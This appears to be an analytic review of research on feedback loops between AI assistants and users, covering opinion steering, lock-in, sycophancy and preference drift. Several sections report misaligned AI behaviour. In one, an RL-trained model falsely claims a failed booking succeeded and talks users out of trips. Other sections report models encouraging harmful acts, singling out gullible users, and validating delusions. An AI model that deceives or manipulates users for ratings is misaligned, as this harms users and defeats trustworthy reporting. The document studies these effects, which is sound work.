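People can also pass on an AI's opinions to a user without meaning to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve or draft social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. They used classifiers to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The models still shifted the opinions expressed in the posts in consistent directions on most topics. For example, Google's Gemma 3 pushed posts toward support for feminism and gun control, and away from atheism.

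To find out what such edits could do in a social network, they adapted a standard model of opinion change. In each round, a person's opinion becomes a mixture of their initial opinion, with weight s for stubbornness, and the average opinion in their neighbours' posts, with weight 1 − s. The AI edits the posts before the neighbours read them:

opinion in edited post = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × AI's neutral point

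Take a population whose average opinion is 0.4, an AI with a neutral point of 0.8, and m = 0.9. A single edit moves the average post from 0.4 to 0.44, a bias of 0.04. With s = 0.3, readers move by 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.028 in the first round. They then write posts that already include this shift, and the AI edits those as well. Each round adds 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 times what the previous round added, so the total is

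0.028 / (1 − 0.63) = 0.076

or 1.9 times the bias of one edit. With less stubborn people (s = 0.1), the total is 0.19, or 4.7 times the bias. This calculation assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and that influence is balanced across the network. Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using edits they had measured from Gemma. When 60% of the users let the AI edit their posts on abortion, average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the bias of a single edit.

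The AI in this model is completely fixed, but people amplify its bias, rather than their own tastes, by reading one another's posts. A user who already agrees with the AI's neutral point gets support from neighbours, while one who disagrees meets opposition that seems to come from them. The size of the effect depends on an assumption about how people respond to edited posts, because Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated the readers and did not test whether real ones respond this way.

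Tsirtsis and colleagues also showed how easily an operator can change a fixed model's bias. X has a feature that uses the language model Grok to explain posts. On 78 posts about abortion, half pro-life and half pro-choice, Grok's explanations echoed the pro-life posts much more often. When the researchers removed one prompt guideline that asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives", they no longer found a statistically significant bias.

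### The lock-in hypothesis

If developers train new models on text or ratings from people whom earlier models influenced, the loop may run through the weights after all. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that this loop eventually fixes a population on false beliefs. In their mathematical model, everyone tries to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every user takes a noisy measurement of it and tells an AI their current belief. The AI combines the beliefs of all N − 1 users, giving each a weight λ₁, and announces the result. The users then combine this announcement, weighted by λ₂, with their own measurements.

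The users' mistake is correlation neglect, since the AI's opinion partly consists of their own. Suppose each user holds one unit of confidence. The AI collects (N − 1) × λ₁ units, and each user takes back λ₂ times that amount. Every trip through the AI therefore multiplies the echoed confidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is below 1, the echoes die away and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially, while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate. The group then settles on what the early rounds suggested and becomes ever more certain of it. (The printed theorem refers to each person's private estimate, which averages their own measurements and so always approaches the truth. The result applies to the combined belief.)

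With 100 users, lock-in requires each side to give the other a trust weight only slightly above 0.1. With one user, it requires at least one side to give the other more weight than itself. Qiu and colleagues caution that having many users doesn't guarantee lock-in, since people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group. They also note that an AI may have knowledge that doesn't come from its users, and that people can check facts.

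In this model, a locked-in belief can still be close to the truth. With 100 users who start without an opinion and a product of 1.1, the group settles on roughly the average of a few thousand early measurements, which misses the truth by only about 2% of the typical error of a single measurement. The group's certainty is unjustified, but a serious mistake requires something outside the model, such as a misconception that most users share from the start.

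Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The simulated people held views taken from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's views. Over 200 rounds, their opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four topics. But the prompts told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so the simulation shows the effects of such trust but is not evidence that real users have it.

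To study real use, they analyzed WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models through a separate website over about a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, from general to specific. Diversity is high when two randomly chosen concepts tend to lie on distant branches. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

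The diversity of these concepts fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. A second test used the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of those dates would suggest that the new version had an effect. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three switches that could be tested. Results on other measures were less consistent for one of the three. In an analysis that followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity, all six estimates pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant.

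A change in trend when a new model version replaces the old one could show that the new model affects what people write, but the proposed loop also requires models to learn from users. The new version may differ from the old one in style or ability for reasons unrelated to that learning. Qiu and colleagues did not observe what the models had learned from users, and they concede that the website's conversations may not have been in the training data, so their argument depends on the website's users resembling other GPT users. The concepts people mention are also an imperfect measure of what they believe, since someone may discuss fewer moral questions because they have started using the model for spreadsheets.

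Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops in diversity occurred. They suggest randomised trials, run either by AI companies or by outside researchers using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. To test the whole loop, a company could train two otherwise identical models, one with recent user data and one without, and randomly assign people to them. If the loop exists, diversity should fall more among users of the first model, and the gap should widen over further rounds of training.

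### Which side moves faster

The system responds orders of magnitude faster through some channels than through others. Lankireddy and colleagues study how the relative speed of learning and taste change affects a recommender that keeps learning while its user's tastes move toward whatever it shows. In a version with only two items, at −1 and 1, the user's taste is ψ and the system's estimate of it is θ. The system shows the item at 1 more often when θ is higher, so the average item shown is tanh(aθ), where a sets how strongly the system favours the item it estimates the user prefers.

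rate of change of θ = ψ − θ

rate of change of ψ = ρ × (tanh(aθ) − ψ)

Here ρ is the user's speed divided by the system's. The user and the system both stop changing only when θ = ψ and ψ = tanh(aψ). If a is 1 or less, the only solution is 0, so every user ends up neutral. If a = 2, there are also solutions at 0.96 and −0.96, and users with even a slight lean end up at one of them. These conditions don't depend on ρ. In Lankireddy and colleagues' general model, too, relative speed changes the path users take but not the set of places where they can end up.

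How fast the user changes relative to the system can still determine which of those places a particular user reaches. Let a = 2, and suppose the user's taste starts at −0.2 but the system's initial estimate is 0.5. If the user changes ten times more slowly than the system, the system corrects its estimate first, and the user ends at −0.96. If the user changes ten times faster, she moves toward the mistaken estimate before the system can correct it and ends at 0.96, with a positive taste like the one the system wrongly estimated.

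Within a conversation, an assistant can adjust to each new message, while most people's convictions probably change more slowly. A wrong guess about the user should therefore not last long if she contradicts it. The risk is that the assistant will closely follow her own initial leaning and feed it back to her.

Memory can reverse the order, because a stored note may stay the same for months while the user changes. If the assistant keeps fitting its answers to the note, the user may drift back toward the preferences recorded there. This is the same mistake as in the example, and it is a good reason to let users correct their profiles.

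When the feedback loop runs through training, users have even more time to change before the model does. If a model is in use for ten weeks before the next update, people can get used to its habits before anyone trains on their ratings. Some of the ratings then come from people whom the model has already changed, and the developer may take their approval as a sign that the model suited them all along. Text that returns to training through the web takes even longer, but people can pass an AI's bias on to others before any retraining.

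An experiment can detect a feedback loop only if it lasts long enough for the loop to close. A three-minute chat can reveal an effect of the current conversation, and several sessions over a few weeks can reveal an effect of memory. Detecting a loop through training requires following people across model versions, with a comparison group that stays on the old version.

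## Whether agreement amplifies the views it agrees with

A user might tell an assistant that her sister behaved selfishly, and the assistant might reply that anyone would feel hurt. Her next message may be a little harsher, and so may the next reply. If each round of agreement strengthens her view, a mild grievance could become a firm conviction within an afternoon. Recommender researchers have a theory of how this happens with videos, and experimenters have begun to test whether it also happens to people who use chatbots.

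### How a recommender amplifies a taste

Kalimeris and colleagues study a recommender that keeps its own estimate of the user as a vector u. An item with vector x gets the score s = u·x, and the system converts the score into a predicted chance that the user will like the item. The conversion function σ (sigma) gives 50% for a score of 0, 73% for a score of 1 and 88% for a score of 2. The central assumption is that the user's real reaction is always a little more extreme than the prediction:

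real chance of liking = σ(s) + γ × a × r(s)

r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

Here γ (gamma) is the user's sensitivity, between 0 and 1, and a is how far the chance can move before it reaches 100% (or 0%, if the score is negative). The drift r(s) has the same sign as the score, so users' existing likes and dislikes grow stronger. It is strongest at scores near 0.7 and fades for firm opinions.

Suppose there is only one item, with a vector of length one, and the user's sensitivity is 0.5. At a score of 0.1, the system predicts a 52% chance that she will like the item, but the real chance is 58%. The system treats the difference as a prediction error and, with a learning rate of 1, raises the score to 0.15. Her real chance of liking the item is now 62%, again higher than predicted. After seven rounds the real chance is 85%, and the next fifty rounds add only about four percentage points.

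Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the length of u increases in every round, at any learning rate, if the items cover every direction of taste and the starting estimate is not exactly zero. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the user's real taste always runs ahead of the estimate, which means the estimate can never settle. They also state that every score grows without changing sign when the items' features are uncorrelated, but this can fail for some items. For example, suppose three films have vectors of equal length at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and a user's vector points at 89 degrees. She barely likes the first film and clearly likes the second. The system mostly shows her the second, which pulls her vector away from the first, and the first film's score can turn negative within one round, so a faint taste may disappear in this model while strong ones grow.

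In simulations that started from real film and song ratings, users moved toward being certain to like some items and certain to reject the rest. The range of recommendations narrowed faster when the recommender favoured top-scoring items more heavily. Amplification was also faster in more sensitive users. When the share of problematic items in a synthetic catalogue was cut from 1% to 0.1%, the system still found them for a user inclined toward them, by way of milder items that resembled them. Making the system learn more slowly weakened the effect.

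Facebook then tested a remedy on a live video recommender. For three weeks, it cut the scores of videos with borderline nudity to a tenth for 37,000 users whose feeds had contained many of them, and compared these users with a control group of the same size. The treated users saw fewer such videos, and their interactions with content rose by up to 2%. The simulations had favoured changing the learning rate, but the team could not do that in a product in use. Cutting the scores would also work if the system had overestimated these users' interest in such videos.

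### A state that can grow

In the film model, an assistant that agrees perfectly changes nothing, because rescaling always returns the user's vector p to length one. The vector represents what the user leans toward but not how strongly, so a casual horror fan and an obsessive one have the same p. Kalimeris and colleagues do not rescale the vector, and in their one-item example a perfect match makes it longer every round. Pure agreement can therefore amplify a preference only if the model lets the vector's length change.

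A minimal model needs only one number, the user's conviction c. In each turn, conviction loses a share d, because people's attention moves on and doubts return. It also gains k × s, where s is how strongly the assistant echoes the user and k is how responsive she is to being echoed:

new c = (1 − d + k × s) × old c

Conviction grows only if k × s exceeds d. With the illustrative values d = 0.05 and k = 0.1, the assistant must echo her with a strength s above 0.5. At s = 0.8, conviction grows by 3% per turn and doubles in about 23 turns. Everyone in the table starts with a conviction of 1.

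| Strength of the echo | Change per turn | After 5 turns | After 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no echo) | −5% | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | −2% | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | +3% | 1.16 | 4.4 |

After five turns, the user with the weak echo is more convinced than the user with none, but both are less convinced than they were at the start. An experiment that compared the groups only at the end would find an effect of agreement even though neither group had become more convinced. Five turns are also too few to show how far apart the second and third users will be after fifty.

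The model has no ceiling, so it can describe only the early part of a spiral. It also treats k as fixed, although some people probably respond much more to an echo than others. The naive user in Chandra and colleagues' Bayesian simulations has a similar threshold, expressed as the share of replies that are sycophantic.

### Why assistants agree, and how often

Preference training can turn a slight liking for agreement into a strong habit. Suppose that raters choose an agreeing answer over an equally informative critical one 55% of the time. The usual kind of reward model treats such choices as differences in score, and gives the agreeing answer a bonus of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.2. Training then maximises the score minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The best policy under that rule multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by

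e^(bonus / weight of the penalty)

With a weight of 0.1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that agreed half the time now agrees 88% of the time. Real training stops short of the best policy, and raters care about other things too, but the example shows that raters can produce a flattering model without being vain.

People seem to prefer agreement to criticism. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people rated advice from a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI on seven-point scales. The sycophantic advice scored 0.64 points higher for quality in one experiment and 0.46 in another, and participants trusted that AI more. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants considered their more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which already leaned toward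 the user. Training on such ratings may therefore make a model more agreeable, but only up to a point.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 models endorsed what users said they had done. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models said the writer was not at fault 51% of the time on average. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. A chart caption describes the 47% as a difference from the human rate, which would put the models at about 86%. If it is a relative increase, they were at about 57%. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more than humans overall.

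A third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible acts. Among replies that clearly took a side, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time on average. A typical model took a side in about 1,400 replies, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one act in ten. Most of the other replies may still have encouraged the user by not objecting.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and counted the considerations for and against the user's leaning in each first reply. The average model was about as one-sided as the ordinary chatbot in their experiment, and newer models were not clearly more one-sided than older ones. Their study dates from May 2026, so it does not cover later models. Neither study measures s in the simple model. That would require knowing how strongly the reply in every turn echoes a particular user's view.

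### After one conversation

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect on users in two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The table shows the difference between the sycophantic and the non-sycophantic AI on seven-point scales, with 95% intervals.

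| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

These effects are large for such a short contact, and the live chat is close to how people use assistants. But both groups got advice from an AI, so the gap may have opened because the sycophantic AI made people surer of themselves, because the other AI made them less sure, or both. In terms of the simple model, the experiment compares a strong echo with a weak or negative one and does not show whether conviction rose above its starting level.

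Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged their views had the opposite effect. The summary gives no effect sizes. Conlon and Schwardmann add that standard models, with no instruction to be sycophantic or critical, had no effect on attitudes in these experiments.

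In their own decision experiment, the ordinary assistant brought people with opposite leanings closer together, although 82% of the 249 researchers asked for a prediction had expected the chat to push people apart. This effect held for moral and non-moral decisions and for simple and complex ones, and it was stronger among people who used AI at least weekly. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

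The decision experiment gives a rough estimate of how one-sided a chat might have to be before it pushes people apart. The gap between the two sides shrank by 0.22 standard deviations when 62% of the assistant's considerations supported the user's leaning, but by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change, when 77% did. If the trend continued in a straight line, the gap would start to widen once about 80% of the considerations supported the user's leaning. This figure is uncertain, and it applies to three-minute chats about decisions that people had only just read about. An assistant that calls a user blameless in a family quarrel may be well past 80%, and that user already has a grievance when the chat begins.

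Agreement can also affect certainty without making choices more extreme. After the ordinary chat, people were 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations more certain that their decision was the best for them, although their decisions had moved toward the other side. They were not significantly more certain that the right choice lay on the side they had first favoured. If a study measured only how certain people felt, this result could look like amplification of their original view.

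These studies suggest that what an assistant tells people matters more than how warmly it says it. Rathje and colleagues attribute the effect on attitudes to one-sided facts, and people's enjoyment of the chat to validation. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting considerations predicted changes in the gap better than agreement did, and that flattery was the weakest predictor. Cheng and colleagues made the delivery more neutral while keeping the content the same, and Lee told reporters that this made no difference, according to Fortune (2026). Making an assistant sound less warm without changing which facts it selects would probably have little effect.

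### Which side moves

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how users influenced a chatbot as well as how it influenced them. Participants debated a controversial topic, such as whether parents should track children by GPS, for at least ten minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot that began by arguing against them. A control group read an opposing statement and could search the web. The table shows the average change on a five-point scale. The three groups add up to 249 people, although the printed total is 259.

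| Group | Change in the person's opinion | Change in the chatbot's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Control (83 people) | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard chatbot (84) | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Chatbot with personal details about the user (82) | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The people who debated with a chatbot did not change their views significantly more than the control group did. The chatbot's position moved further than theirs, even though it was instructed to disagree. In 89 of the 166 debates, the two sides ended closer together mainly because the chatbot had moved, and in 36 mainly because the person had.

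These figures are absolute changes, so they don't show how many people moved toward the chatbot and how many moved away. Jiang and colleagues also conclude that personal details increased the shifts in both the people and the chatbot. But the people's shifts differed by only 0.06 points between the two chatbot groups, which is far too small to distinguish from chance given the spread of the answers. The chatbot's shifts differed by 0.29 points, which falls just short of statistical significance by the same rough calculation.

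The experiment is still relevant to amplification because it shows that how strongly an assistant echoes a user can change within a conversation. An assistant that starts below the threshold because it argues back may rise above it as it gives way. The participants did not appear to become more extreme, but the chatbot conceded only gradually, and few of the chats would have left much time for its agreement to affect them.

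### Long conversations and vulnerable users

The strongest signs of growth over many turns come from people whom researchers selected because they had been harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 19 people and more than 391,000 messages. Some answered a survey for users who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, others came through a support group, and several had appeared in press reports. The team also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion.

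More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages, and when users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched those of human raters nearly as well as the raters' labels matched one another.

These logs can't show how common delusional spirals are, because of how the team chose them. They also can't show that sycophancy distinguishes harmed users from unharmed ones, since the study has no logs from people who used chatbots as heavily and came to no harm. The ordinary chatbot in the decision experiment agreed with users more than it disagreed in all 30 tasks, so both groups probably got a high rate of agreement. *The Dynamics of Delusion* found a link between chatbots' replies and users' later messages,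 but this doesn't settle the question either, since it comes from a similar group of 19 people.

*AI Psychosis* has a comparison group, but its users are simulated. The main group was based on 1,166 Reddit users who had each posted at least 100 times in forums on topics such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling detached from reality. A small language model imitated each person from five of their posts and chatted for 34 turns with GPT-5 and two smaller models. A classifier then scored how delusional each message sounded, from 0 to 1. With GPT-5, the score rose by an average of 0.021 per turn in the main group but fell by 0.013 in the comparison group, which was based on people who didn't post about mental health. The rise must have levelled off, because the main group's scores averaged 0.75 and a steady rise at that rate would have ended above 1.

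The researchers then told the assistant the user's current score before each reply. The assistant became more cautious, and the score of the same kind of simulated user fell by 0.019 per turn instead of rising. Among these studies, this experiment comes closest to moving a conversation across the threshold, because only the assistant's instructions changed.

But it is weak evidence about people. A simulated user can't get bored, talk to a friend or go to bed, and the model playing a troubled person may escalate only because it was given that character. The classifier also learned from posts in the same forums, so it may partly respond to the topic of the conversation. The researchers describe their simulations as stress tests, not predictions of what happens to patients.

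### A trial of growth over several weeks

In single conversations, people come away more confident after one-sided agreement than after disagreement. This doesn't show that ordinary assistants push the average user further in the direction they already leaned, and the broadest experiment found the opposite. The only evidence that views grow stronger over dozens of turns comes from selected logs and simulations, and it covers only people who already had delusional ideas. None of this establishes whether repeated agreement strengthens an ordinary opinion over weeks.

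Whether agreement amplifies a user's views over many sessions would depend on what happens between conversations as well as within them. In the simple model, a five-turn session at an echo of 0.8 multiplies conviction by 1.16. If a user loses 10% of her conviction in the week before the next session, it grows 4% a week overall and after eight weeks is 1.4 times what it was. If she loses 20%, it shrinks 7% a week and after eight weeks is about half what it was. An experimenter who measured only the first session would get the same result in both cases.

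A trial could recruit people with mild and strong views on harmless questions, such as whether to move to a smaller town or whether a colleague treated them unfairly, and randomly assign them to four groups. One group would talk each week with an assistant that raised mostly supporting considerations, another with an ordinary assistant, and a third with an assistant that gave both sides equal weight. The fourth would talk with an assistant about something unrelated. Everyone would rate how strongly they held their view before and after every session, and again a month after the last one. They should also answer separate questions about which way they lean and how sure they are, since certainty can rise while the view becomes more moderate.

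If agreement amplifies views, the first group's ratings should start higher each week than the week before. If they rise during each session and fall back by the following week, agreement has only a temporary effect. If they stay level while the balanced group's ratings fall, agreement protects a view from doubt without strengthening it. Detecting a difference in polarisation of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the effect in the decision experiment, would take more than 1,000 people in each group if the researchers measured it only once. Repeated ratings from the same people would reduce that number.

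Researchers could not ethically assign people prone to delusions to the sycophantic arm of this trial. They could instead reduce the suspected cause for randomly chosen users, as Facebook's test did. A company could randomly give consenting users who show early warning signs either its usual assistant or one that receives a running estimate of their state and replies more cautiously. Both groups should have the same access to human help. Unlike Facebook, the company would have to track what users believe as well as how much they use the product.

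## Whether assistants make users easier to satisfy

If users rate an assistant more highly every month, the assistant may be getting better, or its users may be coming to want what it already supplies. Recommender researchers predict the second change, a drift toward preferences that are easy to satisfy. Researchers can't distinguish the two from ratings alone. The prediction is easiest to follow in a simulation, where the researcher can see every user's tastes directly.

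### Tastes on a circle

In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues represent each user's taste as a direction on a circle, from 0 to 360 degrees, and each item as another direction. As in the film model, affinity is the cosine of the angle between them. Everyone starts near 130 degrees. The recommender shows a feed and the user picks an item from it, where

chance of picking an item is proportional to its share of the feed × e^(β × affinity)

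A user with a small β picks almost at random, while one with a large β reliably picks what they like. Carroll and colleagues made β depend on the user's taste, with peaks of 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270 degrees. With equal amounts of every kind of item in the feed, the average affinity of the chosen item is 0.45 for a user at 80 degrees and 0.86 for a user at 270 degrees. The second user is easier to satisfy because they choose more predictably, so the recommender scores nearly twice as high with the same feed.

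The simulated users also change after each feed. They expect later feeds to resemble its most common items, and their tastes shift toward ones that such feeds would suit. Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximise affinity over the whole interaction and another to maximise it for the next choice only. The table shows each recommender's total affinity, scored in three ways.

| Recommender | Scored by the user's tastes at the time | Scored by their starting tastes | Scored by the tastes they would have had with random feeds |
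|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender did best by the usual measure by moving users' tastes toward 270 degrees, which is 140 degrees from where they began. An item that suits users perfectly at the end therefore has an affinity of −0.77 by their original tastes.

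The penalty is the gap between the first column and each of the others. In the film example, a viewer who started with an affinity of 0.5 for horror and now has 0.97 would incur a penalty of 0.47 for the next horror film. Let r be the score by present tastes, r₀ the score by starting tastes and r* the score by the tastes that random feeds would have produced. Subtracting a third of each gap gives

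r − (r − r₀)/3 − (r − r*)/3 = (r + r₀ + r*)/3

so the penalised recommender simply tries to please three versions of the user at once. It gave up about 30% of the long-horizon recommender's engagement and kept users much closer to their earlier selves.

Because a real company can't see its users' tastes, Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network on records of past feeds and choices, and used it to predict how tastes would change under a new recommender. A penalised recommender trained only on these predictions did nearly as well with the simulated users as one trained on the users directly. The network overestimated the unpenalised recommender's combined score, predicting 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, but it still ranked the penalised and unpenalised recommenders correctly. Carroll and colleagues also had to give the network the rule by which tastes produce choices. A plausible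 formula exists for choices from a feed, but nobody has a comparable one for what a person will type next.

The penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones, so a recommender would be penalized for helping someone learn to love opera. Carroll and colleagues accept this and present the penalty as a cautious default that flags unfamiliar shifts for a closer look.

### Steering, adapting and leaving

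Three processes could produce users who seem easier to satisfy, and the simulation contains two of them. One is steering, in which the long-horizon recommender changes users because training rewards the change. The other is adaptation. The simulated users drift toward 80 degrees even under random feeds, because they prefer to have tastes that the feed will suit. An assistant's users could adapt in the same way to an assistant that is pleasant and always available.

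The simulation excludes the third process because its users must pick an item every time and can never leave, whereas real users can leave. Suppose an assistant has 50 easy-going users, whom it satisfies 90% of the time, and 50 demanding users, whom it satisfies 40% of the time. Each month, half of the users it has disappointed leave. Even if nobody's taste changes, average satisfaction rises from 65% to 76% after three months and 83% after six, because by then 37 of the easy-going users remain and only 6 of the demanding ones.

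| | Steering | Adaptation | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Users, in a direction that raises the system's reward | Users, whether or not anything rewards the change | Only which users remain |
| Must the system learn from users' reactions? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the effect survive if researchers also follow the people who quit? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it appear when the assistant never changes? | No, unless earlier training taught it to steer | Yes | Yes |

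### A model that talks users out of a booking

The best demonstration of steering in language models is still Williams and Carroll's 2024 experiment. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used a second language model to play the users and rate the replies. They trained the first model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, then repeated the process with the updated model. The model raised its ratings in a different way in each of the four kinds of conversation.

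In the therapy conversations, users who wanted to drink or steal gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them, so the model learned to do that. In political conversations, it learned to agree with whatever view the question implied. Neither result requires users to change, because the model learned to give responses they already liked.

The booking conversations are a closer example of preference drift. The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails, and users give poor ratings when the assistant admits it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. It also learned to cast doubt on the trip, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" Because the assistant could not book the ticket, a user who no longer wanted it would be easier to satisfy.

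The fourth kind involved users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. In the simulation, those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. The assistant got better ratings later by changing what users did, which has the same structure as Carroll and colleagues' story of the conspiracy theorist. The conversations lasted one or two turns, so this kind of steering doesn't need a long horizon.

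Williams and Carroll call the setup of the fourth kind unrealistic, and they wrote the simulated users to reward harmful replies. They answer this objection with an experiment in which only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful replies. The model still learned to give those users harmful replies, while behaving properly with the other 98%. It recognised the 2% from background details that hinted at gullibility. So a chatbot may learn to encourage a relapse in some users even if most people would mark it down for that. But the simulated users start fresh in every conversation, so the experiment can't show whether a person's wants would change over a month.

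The obvious remedies were unreliable. Adding safety data to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, point to a growing body of work that sees substantial promise in optimising language models with simulated users. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) includes an experiment with much gentler users than Williams and Carroll's. These users praise some real feature of every answer, never ask for changes and accept refusals without complaint, while the model keeps updating on their reactions. They do not reward harm, so a model that went wrong would have to do so for a different reason from the one Williams and Carroll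 identified.

Real ratings can also change an assistant, as OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025 showed. No one has yet demonstrated with real people the second half of the loop, in which the rewarded assistant changes what its users want.

### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

Adaptation is easier to study, because researchers can keep the assistant fixed and measure how users change. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people. The experiments used GPT-4o with instructions that stayed the same throughout. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, and the challenging version looked for flaws in the user's reasoning. The neutral version presented several perspectives, and a second pass removed any remaining validation from its replies. The researchers didn't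 train any version on participants' reactions, so any change in the participants can't have come from the experiment rewarding the assistant for steering them.

In the first experiment, people said that in a conversation about a personal problem, they valued emotional support and reassurance about their own worth far more from someone close to them than from an AI. They valued practical advice equally from either. In the second, participants rated the sycophantic assistant higher than the neutral one on emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and esteem (0.73), the things people look for in friends, but no higher on information. In the third, people who had just talked to the sycophantic assistant expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them (0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through (0.26).

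The fourth experiment ran for three weeks with 1,364 people. One group had no assistant, and everyone else had twelve conversations with an assistant about personal matters. The topics involved questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that flattery could do harm. The table compares the group with a sycophantic assistant to the group with a neutral one.

| Outcome | Difference | In standard deviations |
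|---|---|---|
| Gap between seeking advice from the AI and from close others | Narrower by 0.37 points out of 7 | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 | 0.20 lower |
| Gap between feeling understood by the AI and by people | 0.13 points against 0.56 | 0.25 narrower |
| Time spent with other people | None detected | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | None detected | −0.08 |
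| Intellectual humility | None detected | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | None detected | 0.06 |
| Rating oneself above the people in one's life | Not significant (p = 0.08) | 0.11 |

Over the three weeks, people using the sycophantic assistant felt no better than people using the other two. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant didn't lead them to blame the other party in a conflict more. The effects were also no stronger among people with few social ties or high trust in AI.

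The effects are small. People saw their friends as often as before and felt as understood by them, but were less satisfied with the time they spent together. Ibrahim and colleagues think the assistant raised the standard by which people judged their friends. A statistical analysis partly supports this, since the narrower gap between how understood people felt by friends and by the assistant accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. If they are right, users became slightly harder for other people to satisfy, but not for the assistant.

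The timing doesn't look much like a drift either. The narrower gap in advice-seeking appeared early and then persisted. If users were becoming easier to please, their ratings of the same assistant should have risen steadily on every measure. Of the things participants rated after every conversation, only feeling understood rose over the three weeks, while helpfulness and good mood did not. Feeling understood also rose in the neutral group, though less steeply. The advice measure has no true baseline, because the survey before the trial asked about AI chatbots in general and the weekly ones asked about the participant's own assistant. The trial therefore allows a comparison between the two groups, but not a measurement of how far either one moved.

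The fifth experiment suggests why no drift may be needed. Another 500 people had three short exchanges with each version, unlabelled and in random order, and then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was picked by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Participants had used the assistants for only a few minutes, so they already liked being affirmed when they arrived.

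### After talking to an AI, and after talking to a person

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which people described a recent emotional event and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second. The human listeners were strangers and had the same instructions to be supportive.

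Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that people become more likely to choose whichever kind of partner they happen to get first.

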